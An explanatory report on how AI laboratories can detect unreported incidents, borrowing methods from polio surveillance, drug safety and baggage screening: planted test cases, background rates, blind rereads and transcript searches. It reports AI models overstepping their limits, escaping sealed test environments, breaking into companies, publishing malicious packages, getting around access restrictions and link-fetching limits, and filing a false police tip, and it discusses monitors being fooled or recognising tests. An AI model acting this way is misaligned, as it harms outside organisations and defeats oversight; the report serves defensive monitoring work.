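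Choosing among three suggestions instead of 815 incidents saves an editor a great deal of time. But every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test doesn't show whether the software can recognise a new one. The software always produces a ranking, even when none of the suggestions is right, so a hurried editor could file the first report of a new failure under an old incident that resembles it.

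Russo and colleagues could test this by removing all trace of some incidents from the database and checking whether reports about them receive noticeably lower similarity scores. If they do, the software could return "none of these" below a certain score. Until someone runs that test, editors should use the software to find likely matches and decide for themselves whether a report describes something new.

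### One model behind many products

Many companies build products on the same AI model, so a fault in the model can affect all of those products. An analyst who compares products can then miss the fault. Suppose dangerous medical advice makes up 3% of reports for every product built on one model and 0.2% for products built on other models. The database again has 10,000 reports, 100 of them about the product the analyst is checking.

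| Products built on the faulty model | Comparison | Reporting odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only this one | This product with all others | 15 |
| This one and others, with 6,000 reports in total | This product with all others | 1.6 |
| The same products | The faulty model with all other models | 15 |

In the second row, many products in the comparison group have the same fault, so the product no longer stands out. Grouping reports by model restores the ratio. If every product used the model, grouping would fail too, and the analyst would have to compare the model's versions or use incident rates.

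Drug regulators routinely screen reports by active substance so that they don't miss a side effect whose reports are spread across dozens of brands. They also assess related drugs together, as they did with the tattoo reactions. An AI model is less uniform than an active substance, because developers update it and each company adds its own instructions and tools. Analysts should therefore compare both models and products.

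Analysts can also compare products that use the same version of a model. If only one of ten such products has many reports of dangerous advice, the model alone is unlikely to be the cause. They should first check whether that product has more users asking medical questions, and then look at its instructions and tools.

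## Testing whether the system would still catch a real incident

An office that has confirmed no incidents for a year can still test whether its reporting system works. It can count reports of events that look like incidents but aren't, plant artificial incidents, and check whether reviewers still judge old reports the same way. These tests suit rare failures, whereas an office that handles a common harm, such as AI-enabled fraud, has enough real cases to measure its sensitivity directly.

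### Counting paralysis that polio did not cause

Polio can cause acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness that leaves a child's limbs limp. Several other conditions can cause it too, including the nerve disorder Guillain-Barré syndrome. Polio programmes ask doctors to report every child under 15 with this kind of paralysis, whatever the likely cause, and laboratories test the children's stool for the virus.

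Where polio has been eliminated, every report of a paralysed child has another cause, and programmes count these reports to check that cases are still being reported. *Surveillance Indicators*, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains that these other causes paralyse children at a constant rate. A country that reports at least one case of paralysis per 100,000 children a year, and finds no polio among them, can be reasonably confident that it has none. If it reports fewer, it may be missing polio cases too.

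This expected number is a background rate, the rate at which people should report look-alikes if the system is working. Paralysis suits the method because vaccination removes polio but not the other causes of paralysis, so the rate doesn't fall as the campaign succeeds. A child with Guillain-Barré syndrome also goes through the same steps as a child with polio. The parents have to seek help, a doctor has to report the case, and someone has to get a stool sample to a laboratory in time.

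The current minimums, in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025), depend on a country's risk.

| Country's situation | Minimum non-polio cases per 100,000 children under 15 a year | Where the minimum applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polio present continuously | 3 | Each area within the country |
| Outbreak of less than 12 months | 3 | Each area within the country |
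| High risk of polio arriving or emerging | 2 | Each area within the country |
| Low risk | 1 | The country as a whole |

Programmes also have to collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of the children, because a case that nobody can test doesn't help to rule out polio.

A small district can miss the minimum by chance. With 100,000 children and a true rate of one case per 100,000 a year, it would have no cases in 37% of years. The Initiative's district target therefore covers only districts with at least 100,000 children and requires 80% of them to reach the minimum.

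Rich countries can fall short as well. England recorded eight cases in children under 15 in 2025, or 0.08 per 100,000, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Analysis of acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis* (2026). England's definition leaves out paralysis with a known non-infectious cause, so the shortfall is smaller than it looks. But the agency acknowledges doctors may have under-reported such cases for years, and the government made them notifiable by law in April 2025.

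### Diseases without a natural rate

CDC knows of few other vaccine-preventable diseases with a rate like this, but serious infection with the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* may be one. The vaccine protects only against type b, and the other types infect about 1.6 in every 100,000 children under five each year. A US state that reports no serious infections of any type is probably not looking for them.

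Measles programmes count discarded cases in a similar way. WHO's usual minimum is two per 100,000 people a year, but this number is a convention. The frequency of fevers with a rash depends on which other infections are going around, and CDC knows of no external standard for how many suspected cases a country should find. A very low count can show that a country is hardly looking for measles, but meeting the minimum is weaker evidence of good surveillance than meeting the minimum for paralysis.

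The United States began tracking suspected measles cases that were later ruled out in 1997 and stopped in January 2006. Many counties ruled out cases themselves without telling the state, and collecting details about patients who didn't have measles took scarce resources. The decision to stop was understandable, but it came after the country had eliminated measles, when a measure of whether doctors were still looking for it would have been most useful.

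CDC suggests counting the laboratory tests that doctors order, because "if no testing is being done, no one is looking". It also suggests checking whether a country still detects the cases that travellers bring in. PAHO's weekly reports worked less well. Clinics had to send one even if they had seen no paralysis, but an evaluation in Venezuela suggested that local staff sent them without looking for cases. A weekly form on which an AI team ticks "no incidents" would probably be just as uninformative.

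### How Nigeria missed polio with excellent indicators

In August 2016, Nigeria reported two cases of wild polio in the north-eastern state of Borno, two years after its last known case. Two more followed in September. The viruses were most closely related to one last found in Borno in 2011, so polio had probably circulated there undetected for about five years.

Nigeria's indicators were above target that year. Hamisu and colleagues (2018) report a national rate of 19.5 non-polio cases per 100,000 children, against a target of two, and adequate stool samples for 98% of cases, against a target of 80%. Every state, including Borno, met the main targets.

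But an insurgency had cut off much of Borno, and polio staff could not enter about 30% of its communities. A later analysis of satellite images suggested that neither vaccinators nor surveillance staff had reached 130,000 to 210,000 of the 469,000 young children in the inaccessible areas.

An average can't reveal such a gap. If a state finds 19.5 cases per 100,000 among two-thirds of its children and none among the rest, its overall rate is still 13, more than six times the target. Setting a higher target would not help much, because staff could meet it by finding more cases in places they already reach. National averages hid gaps in countries other than Nigeria too. According to *Surveillance Systems to Track Progress Toward Polio Eradication*, 19 of 20 African countries met the target nationally in 2016, but only 11 met it in every area.

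The Initiative now sets local targets for countries at risk and warns that national figures can hide blind spots. As Borno shows, state figures can hide them too. A list of the communities that nobody could visit would have been a better warning there than any rate.

### An expected rate of AI look-alikes

An AI laboratory could set a background rate of false alerts per million sessions. The imaginary laboratory from earlier sections has 10 million sessions and about 10,000 false alerts a month, or 1,000 per million. The monthly count varies by about 100 by chance, so even a fall to 9,500 would need explaining. The laboratory should also break the rate down, as in this invented month.

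| Type of agent | Sessions | Look-alikes flagged | Per million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 6 million | 8,400 | 1,400 |
| Customer service | 3.5 million | 1,590 | 454 |
| Unattended overnight work | 0.5 million | 10 | 20 |
| All | 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The total number of reports is what the laboratory expected, but few come from the overnight agents. The laboratory needs to find out whether those agents do work that rarely looks suspicious or whether their logs are not reaching the monitor.

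No one has tested whether harmless AI sessions that look like incidents occur at a steady enough rate for this. The causes of paralysis don't change when a company releases a new model, but the number of these sessions might halve or triple. A laboratory can partly correct for this by running its monitor on the same archive of old sessions every month. If the monitor flags as many as before, any change in the live rate comes from the sessions rather than the monitor.

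Authorised security tests may provide a better standard, because the laboratory has a separate record of them. If the security team's calendar lists 2,100 sessions in which staff made an agent attack something, and the monitor flagged 2,000 of them, it caught about 95% of the staged attacks. CDC's check on imported measles is similar, because officials also have an independent reason to expect cases. Security tests measure sensitivity only to attacks that staff thought of staging, which may be more blatant than real ones.

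A minimum rate also gives people a reason to pad the numbers. A health officer who is two cases short in December could record a child with a sprained ankle as paralysed, and an AI team could lower its monitor's threshold until the monitor flags enough trivial events to meet the minimum. Nigeria's rate was nearly 20 times the rate of one per 100,000 that CDC's guidance treats as normal. Doctors there may have reported milder weakness, or paralysis may be more common, so the high rate isn't evidence of padding, but it doesn't rule padding out either.

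The Global Polio Eradication Initiative advises countries with continuous polio to validate about 10% of their paralysis cases. A tenth of 10,000 alerts would be too many for the AI laboratory to check, but someone outside the team could reread 50 at random and check whether each really resembles an incident. The laboratory should also investigate unusually high rates and avoid rewarding anyone for reaching the minimum.

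### Planting threats in airport scanners

A background rate shows that reports that resemble real incidents still arrive, but not that reviewers would recognise a real incident among them. Airports test whether screeners would recognise a real threat by using threat image projection. The scanner adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, and the screener has to spot it.

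*Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. If a screener doesn't respond to a planted image within a set time, a message tells them they missed it. They also get a message if they find the image or raise an alarm over a bag without one. The scanner records which images it planted, so the airport can calculate each screener's sensitivity. According to *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, regulators in many countries require the system, and airports use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

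Planting test cases also changes the work being measured, because screeners see threats more often and learn at once whether they were right. If the laboratory adds 50 planted cases to the 109 alerts that people read each month, the share of cases that look like true incidents rises from 8% to 37%. Doing this every month also helps reviewers catch real incidents, which arrive in the same queue. If the laboratory plants cases only during an annual audit, it measures only how attentive reviewers are during that audit.

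It is less clear whether planting cases makes people better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers tried in the laboratory, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved detection was giving searchers short periods of common targets with feedback, which also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting cases in simulated screening was no better than having two people read every image. The main reason to plant cases is therefore to measure how well people detect them.

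### What 45 finds out of 50 show

Suppose reviewers find 45 of 50 planted cases, or 90%. Chance affects which cases they happen to miss, so their true sensitivity could be higher or lower. A standard method, the Wilson interval, estimates the range:

centre = (45 + 1.92) / (50 + 3.84) ≈ 87%

margin = 1.96 × √(45 × 5 / 50 + 0.96) / (50 + 3.84) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 79% to 96%. The added numbers come from 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. Its square is 3.84, half of that is 1.92, and a quarter is 0.96. The table shows how the interval narrows if reviewers find 90% of a larger number.

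| Planted | Found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88–92% |

Fifty planted cases are enough to correct a count of real incidents for those reviewers missed. If a laboratory finds nine real incidents, a sensitivity of 79% to 96% implies a total between 9.4 and 11.4. That range is much narrower than the uncertainty from chance variation in the nine. However, 50 cases are too few to detect a moderate decline in sensitivity. If reviewers find only 38 of the next 50, the drop from 90% to 76% just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Planting 50 cases a month would also take 17 of the team's 100 hours, so the laboratory might plant 15 to 20 a month and compare each half-year's results with the last.

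The overall figure can also hide poor detection of one kind of failure. The 45 finds might include all 40 planted file deletions but only five of ten planted deceptions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that, in a large study of people playing a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Planting many file deletions may therefore do little to improve detection of deception. A laboratory should plant its rarest and most serious kinds of failure more often than they really occur, and report the results for each kind separately.

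A planted case tests the steps that come after the point where it enters. A transcript added to the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. One added to the session logs also tests the monitor and the second check, and the laboratory can trace which step missed it. A staged customer complaint tests whether support staff pass complaints on. None of these cases shows whether a real customer would notice the harm.

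### Making planted cases realistic

Airport screeners judged that 24% of a sample of planted images had visible flaws. A gun might pass through the heel of a shoe, float at an odd angle above packed clothes, or look distorted. If 12 of the 50 planted cases had such flaws and reviewers caught all 12 because of them, they found only 33 of the 38 realistic cases. That would lower the estimated catch rate to 87% and the bottom of the interval to 73%.

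Reviewers can recognise a planted transcript by a session number that matches no customer, or by wording the agent never uses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) shows a way to reduce this risk. Ghafouri took 193 correct records of AI agents working with anonymised files of real patients and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped blood test. Another 60 copies had only harmless edits, to check that reviewers weren't just reacting to the editing. Six AI models then judged every record separately.

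Because each faulty record had a correct twin, Ghafouri could subtract the false alarms. Models given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and about the same share of the faulty records whose answer was unchanged. They couldn't distinguish the two, but a test without the twins would have put their sensitivity at over 50%. When the models were also given the agent's actions and the system's replies, they flagged only about 7% of the correct records and detected most of the errors.

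Showing the models the agent's written reasoning didn't improve the overall result, and it made them worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a value. The benchmark's original automatic grader accepted all 38 records with a skipped blood test. Models and a rule-based checker with access to the full patient record together caught 97% of the errors. These were simple errors in tidy tasks, so the models would probably catch fewer of the subtle failures that AI laboratories worry about.

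Planted cases also have to stay out of the incident record. One person outside the review team can keep a list of them that reviewers can't see, and remove each case from the record after the reviewer has given a verdict. That person should also check the list before anyone alerts a customer or a regulator. Reviewers must treat every case as real until the list-keeper says otherwise. If they start to assume that dramatic cases are drills, the planted cases will have made the system worse.

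### When an AI recognises the test

An AI reviewer that has learned that many alarming transcripts are planted might assume that a real one is planted too and excuse it, much as monitors reading Claude Mythos 5's reasoning would have mistaken a real environment for a simulated one. It might also flag planted transcripts because they look artificial, which would inflate its measured sensitivity.

A laboratory can check how recognisable its planted cases are by giving a separate copy of the reviewing model 50 planted and 50 real transcripts and asking which are which. A model that can't tell will get about 50 right. If it gets 70 right, the planted cases contain clues, and the laboratory should compare how often the reviewing model flags the planted cases the copy recognised with how often it flags the others. A score near 50 is only partly reassuring, since a model might pick up on clues without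 being able to report them. No one has tested how much recognition distorts planted-case results in real monitoring.

If a laboratory stages a tempting situation to test its monitor, the agent may suspect a test and behave well, leaving the monitor nothing to catch. Planted transcripts of misbehaviour avoid this problem because no agent is running. However, they test only detection, so a laboratory can't use them to estimate how often its agents misbehave.

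### Missing rare cases and seeing too many

Experiments have found that people's judgement can change in either direction when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated X-ray images of baggage for particular objects. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did.

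Other researchers have found this prevalence effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A reviewer who sees one true alert in a thousand is therefore likely to miss a larger share of them than an equally trained reviewer who sees them daily.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite error. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and they started to call purple dots blue. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this, and neither did paying them to be consistent.

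The same thing happened with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening. Participants who reviewed 240 proposals for scientific studies rejected more of the ambiguous ones when unethical ones became rare. An incident reviewer might start to confirm small lapses that they would have discarded in a busier year, which would hide some of the improvement from better containment.

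*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) explains much of the conflict. Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot experiment and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, with and without telling people after each dot whether they had been right. With feedback, people became stricter and called fewer dots blue, because they learned that most of their mistakes were false alarms when blue dots were rare. Without it, they became looser, perhaps because they noticed only that they kept answering "no".

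The result held for rounded and bumpy shapes, except that people who had the feedback session first stayed strict afterwards and did not widen the category. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended the explanation to searching for a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, the 106 people who got feedback missed more of them, while another 98 who got none missed no more than usual but raised more false alarms.

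Reviewers in an incident office usually hear about it when a colleague overturns a case they confirmed, but seldom when they discard a real one. That should make them stricter, as feedback did in the experiments. Editors of a public database who rarely learn the truth about any entry may be more likely to widen their definition of an incident. Both are guesses based on laboratory tasks that take seconds, and nobody has tested them on people who spend 20 minutes reading a transcript.

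The remedies have modest support. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty answers that people can correct if given the chance, so a reviewer should be able to reopen a case they have just closed. The EU limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over a session.

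### Whether AI reviewers make the same errors

An AI model that reads each report separately, with fixed instructions, has no memory of how rare incidents have become, so it can't become less attentive or widen its definition of an incident over time. It can still be affected if a laboratory trains it on recent data or gives it many reports at once.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), trained a tiny neural network on a stream of examples in which one category became rare. Unlike the people in Levari's study, the network was biased towards the common category, recognising all of the common examples but only 61% of the rare ones. The network was far simpler than a language model, but a laboratory that retrains a monitor on its own data from months with few incidents should watch for the same result.

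Language models' previous answers can also influence their next ones. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes three models that each rated the same 30 research proposals 200 times in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, and the other two models showed similar patterns. If incident reviews work the same way, a model that has just discarded a report would be slightly more likely to confirm the next one. A laboratory can avoid this problem by giving the model one report at a time. The share of good proposals stayed the same throughout the experiment, so the result isn't yet evidence of concept change.

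A sudden change is a bigger danger for AI reviewers than gradual drift. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewers that check an education company's chatbots and lesson tools. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one reviewer, the share of answers it passed as factually accurate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, even though the answers were no worse.

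The company's usual problem was false alarms. A second model did not confirm 94% of the 140,000 failures that the reviewers flagged in six months. The team relaxed the definitions, chose a model for each reviewer and, for most reviewers, required the same result from several runs before flagging a failure. On a set of test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

Such strictness could easily have made the reviewers miss real failures, so the team also planted 570 severe ones. The 21 reviewers caught all of them. For the reviewer with only 12 planted cases, a perfect score shows a sensitivity of at least 73.5%, and for the one with 79, at least 95.4%. The team deliberately made the planted failures unambiguous, so the test provides little evidence about subtle ones. If each run has a 95% chance of flagging a subtle failure and the runs err independently, five runs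 will all flag it only 77% of the time.

Once an office knows how often its AI reviewer misses failures, it can correct its counts. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI reviewers that check customer transactions, recommends doing so with the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a reviewer flags 5% of sessions, with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the true prevalence is about 6.8%. This calculation works for common failures but is unreliable for rare ones. For the imaginary laboratory's month with ten incidents, it gives ten if the false-positive rate is exactly 0.1%, about minus 100 if the rate is 0.101%, and about minus 1,100 if it is 0.11%. A laboratory with rare incidents has to check the flagged sessions instead and divide the number of confirmed incidents by the sensitivity.

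### Rereading old reports blind

To detect a change in its reviewers' judgement, an office can keep a fixed set of old reports with agreed verdicts, mix some into the queue each quarter with names and dates altered, and compare the new verdicts with the agreed ones. Sampling rejected reports has a different purpose, which is to find incidents that reviewers missed. The fixed set needs clear incidents, reports that resemble incidents but clearly aren't, and ambiguous cases. The table uses invented figures to show how different changes in judgement might affect the share of each group that reviewers confirm as incidents.

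| State of the reviewers | Clear incidents | Ambiguous cases | Clear look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 95% | 50% | 2% |
| Stricter | 85% | 28% | 0.4% |
| Looser | 98% | 66% | 5% |
| Less skilled | 85% | 45% | 6% |

Reviewers find 85% of the planted incidents in both the second and fourth rows, so it takes the look-alikes to tell the rows apart. Stricter reviewers can still tell incidents from look-alikes as well as before, but they need examples of where the line is. Less skilled reviewers make more errors of both kinds and need training or better evidence. Lyu and colleagues found a change in strictness in their experiments, where people moved the line but their ability to distinguish the colours hardly changed.

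The ambiguous cases are the most sensitive part of the test set and the hardest to assemble, because experts have to agree that a case is ambiguous. Human reviewers remember cases they have seen, so an office with few reviewers will soon run out of unfamiliar ones. AI reviewers don't remember earlier cases if each run starts afresh, so a laboratory can run the whole set whenever a vendor updates the model or someone edits the instructions. The laboratory should keep the set private, since a model trained on the cases and their verdicts would score well by repeating the verdicts instead of judging the cases.

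## Searching for incidents that nobody reported

Planted cases show how well an office handles the reports and sessions it receives, but they can't reveal real incidents that produced no report or alert. Someone has to look for those incidents, which epidemiologists call active search. Polio programmes do this by testing sewage for the virus.

### Polio without patients

People infected with polio shed the virus in their stool for weeks, whether or not they feel ill. Technicians take sewage from a treatment plant or a main sewer, concentrate it and test it for the virus. One sample can cover more than 100,000 people without any of them having to see a doctor.

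Counting paralysed children is a less reliable way to detect the virus when infections are few. Roughly one infection in 200 causes paralysis in unvaccinated people, so if 600 of them caught the virus, there would still be a 5% chance that none was paralysed. A case was even less likely in Israel, which had used only the injected vaccine since 2005. That vaccine protects well against paralysis but much less against infection of the gut. Nearly all children had received it, so they could pass the virus on without becoming ill.

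In spring 2013, sewage from Rahat, a town in southern Israel, tested positive for wild poliovirus. Further tests found the virus in samples from as early as February and at sampling sites in other parts of the country. In August, the health authorities began giving children the oral vaccine, which protects the gut, and the virus disappeared from the sewage during 2014. Nobody was paralysed, so Israel would have missed the outbreak even if doctors had reported every case of paralysis.

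More recently, a sewage sample from Hamburg in October 2025 contained wild poliovirus related to strains from Afghanistan. The German authorities knew of no patients. A single positive sample may come from one infected traveller, so the sensible response is to take more samples. Repeated positives from several places, as in Israel, mean the virus is spreading.

An AI laboratory can search its transcripts for unreported incidents much as health officials test sewage for unreported infections, because an agent leaves a log whether or not anyone notices harm. Transcripts are more informative than sewage because they identify the session, while sewage doesn't identify the patient. But a search misses sessions whose logs are stored somewhere else, just as sewage tests miss households that aren't connected to the sampled sewer.

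### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests and stopped running such tests.

The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had turned up three incidents across six runs. In four of those runs, Claude had attacked the same company. The earliest incident dated from April. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

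Other people had dealt with part of the damage without knowing that an AI model had caused it. The software repository's security system removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security firms, which routinely download new packages to check them. Those firms presumably treated it as ordinary malware. Only Anthropic had the transcript that connected the package to an AI model, so an outside report would probably never have come.

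Anthropic's routine monitoring had not caught the incidents either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can easily miss six runs among 141,006. A random 10% sample, for example, would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six and only about a 0.3% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents.

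### A fourth incident outside the list

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator, Anthropic's staff found a set that the July search had missed. The set came from tests that also had internet access, and it included the fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January.

The missed incident was not among the 141,006 runs, so reading them more carefully would not have found it. The July search depended on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests could have reached the internet, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about this. A laboratory looking for containment failures should therefore include the environments it believes are sealed.

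The sensitivity of a search is the product of two shares:

sensitivity of the search = share of incidents on the list × share of listed incidents recognised

Three of the four incidents now known were on the list in Anthropic's July search, and Anthropic recognised all three, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. The true sensitivity could be lower, because this figure leaves out incidents that are still unknown.

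A small share of missing records can hide a large share of incidents. Suppose a laboratory has run 10 million sessions but its archive holds only 9.6 million, and its search detects 90% of the incidents in the archive. If incidents are spread evenly across sessions, the search finds about 86% of them (0.96 × 0.9). If half of all incidents are in the missing 4% of sessions, it finds 45%. The second case is quite plausible, because a session run by a contractor on unusual equipment may be both poorly logged and poorly contained.

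To check its list, a laboratory needs records kept for other reasons, such as computing bills, access keys and contracts with outside testers. If the bills show 10 million sessions and the archive holds 9.6 million, the laboratory has to find the other 400,000 or disclose that it hasn't searched them. Borno's polio programme lacked the equivalent, a list of communities its staff could not visit. Anthropic discovered its gap by accident while preparing material for an outsider. Comparing the two counts before a search would find such gaps more dependably.

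### What finding four out of four proves

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), these included transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and subagents (copies of a model that work for another copy). The two-stage scan described earlier, which began by looking for signs of internet access, found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

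Four cases are too few to measure the scan's sensitivity precisely, even though it found all four. If the scan caught each incident with probability s, it would catch all four with probability s⁴. That is at least 5% whenever s is at least the fourth root of 0.05, or about 47%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the scan could still miss half of such incidents. Showing a sensitivity of at least 90% would require finding 29 out of 29.

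Counting runs instead of incidents wouldn't help much. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, and finding all seven would raise the lower limit to 65%. But four of those runs were attempts at the same test by the same model against the same company, so a scan that caught one would probably catch the others.

Even 47% is generous, because the calculation assumes the four incidents are a fair sample of those the scan was meant to find. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, and could have chosen signs of internet access it had seen in them. All four also came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, so they show little about how well the scan detects other kinds of failure, such as an agent that damages files inside the company without using the internet. The first stage looks for signs of internet access, so it would probably not pass on that agent's transcript.

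The scan found no new incidents, so the 481 million transcripts probably contain few others that resemble the known ones. Even if the scan catches only 47% of such incidents, it would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one if there had been five more. Planting altered copies of the known transcripts, with different targets and methods, would test the scan better than finding the originals again.

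It is better to search transcripts for public network addresses than for a model's statements that it has reached the real internet, because the addresses don't depend on the model's account of what it is doing. In its written reasoning during the incident, Claude Mythos 5 described 72% of the replies it received as part of a simulation and clearly called replies signs of the real internet only three times. A search for such statements would have depended on those three remarks.

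The August review also found near misses. When Anthropic ran monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had exploited several mistakes in how their test environments were set up. None of these led to a break-in outside the test environment, so nobody outside could have reported them. But a laboratory can use them to see which barriers failed and repair those before an agent does any damage.

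### A false tip among the spam

A search that reports nothing as severe as a break-in leaves room for milder incidents. On 9 October, a month after publishing the results of its wide scan, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

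- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged these cases much less serious than the break-ins and their effects minimal. It told each agency involved.

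The best-documented case involves a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of them. The police first learned of this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

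The discovery therefore came from the developer's side, as it had with the break-ins. The police had held the evidence for 81 days, but the spam filter had caught it and nobody had a reason to look. Good spam filters protect people from false tips, but they also make it less likely that anyone will report the AI that sent the tips. An office that suspects this kind of failure could ask a few website owners to search their spam for submissions that match the dates and network addresses in its own logs.

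*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the city's police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. A company can be slow to notice an incident or slow to tell anyone about it, and the two delays need different remedies. More frequent searches shorten the first, while a deadline that starts at discovery, as in most reporting laws, shortens only the second. A laboratory should record the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification so that outsiders can see which step was slow.

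The UK's AI Security Institute discovered another case sooner because it was watching its own cybersecurity test, for which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August. This case is not one of the four incidents in Anthropic's scan, and some of the relevant transcripts may be held by another organisation.

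### Reading at random or where the risk is

The institute could have found its problem by reading a few transcripts at random. Nine of the 43 runs were bad, so a random sample of ten would include at least one bad run 93% of the time. Reading at random works well when a failure is this common.

Random sampling is nearly useless for rare failures, such as the imaginary laboratory's ten incidents in 10 million sessions. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would almost never contain one, and finding none would still be compatible with up to about 3,000 incidents a month (3 / 10,000 of 10 million).

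Suppose the laboratory instead reads the 10,000 sessions in which an agent contacted an unapproved outside address, and six of the ten incidents are among them. Reviewers who recognise 90% of incidents would find five or six. Those sessions are 0.1% of the total but contain 60% of the incidents, so an hour spent reading them would find, on average, 600 times as many incidents as an hour spent reading random sessions. A much cruder way of choosing 10,000 sessions would still beat a random sample if they contained more than 0.1% of the incidents.

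A targeted search can only find the kinds of failure its designers thought of. Even if the laboratory repeated this search every month, it would miss the other four incidents, because they involved no outside address. A random sample gives every session the same chance of being read, so it can reveal a kind of failure that nobody expected, if that kind is common enough. It also gives an upper limit on the failure rate across all sessions, which a targeted search can't do.

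How to divide the work depends on how many unnoticed incidents the laboratory could accept. To rule out more than that number, it needs a random sample of about this size:

random sessions to read = 3 × all sessions / largest acceptable number of unnoticed incidents

The table applies this to three kinds of failure, with invented limits. As before, a person needs 20 minutes to read a session.

| Failure | Largest acceptable number a month | Random sessions to read | Reading time |
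| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent gives a customer wrong information | 100,000 | 300 | 100 hours |
| Agent deletes a customer's files | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3,300 hours |
| Agent breaks into another company's system | 10 | 3 million | 1 million hours |

A reasonable rule is to start with the random sample if the reviewers have time for it, as in the first row. They will either find the failure or show that it is less common than the limit. Otherwise, they should put about nine-tenths of their search time into targeted reading and the rest into reading random sessions. The one-tenth share is a matter of judgement. It is too small to rule out rare incidents, but without it the laboratory would look only for failures it already knows about.

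The laboratory should also divide the random sessions among types of agent. The overnight agents account for 5% of its sessions, so a simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Reading 100 from each of the three types would reveal more about the overnight agents, which people watch least. To estimate a total for the laboratory, analysts would have to weight each type by its share of all sessions.

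Software can read far more sessions than people can, which makes the second row feasible and perhaps the third. But if the software recognises only half of the incidents, finding none in 10,000 random sessions would be consistent with up to about 6,000 incidents a month, twice as many as if it recognised them all.

### When an outside event should start a search

Anthropic began its search because a competitor published an embarrassing report. It responded quickly, but by then the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months. If a search in February or March had found that break-in and led Anthropic to check the same partner's other tests, Anthropic might have prevented the three later ones.

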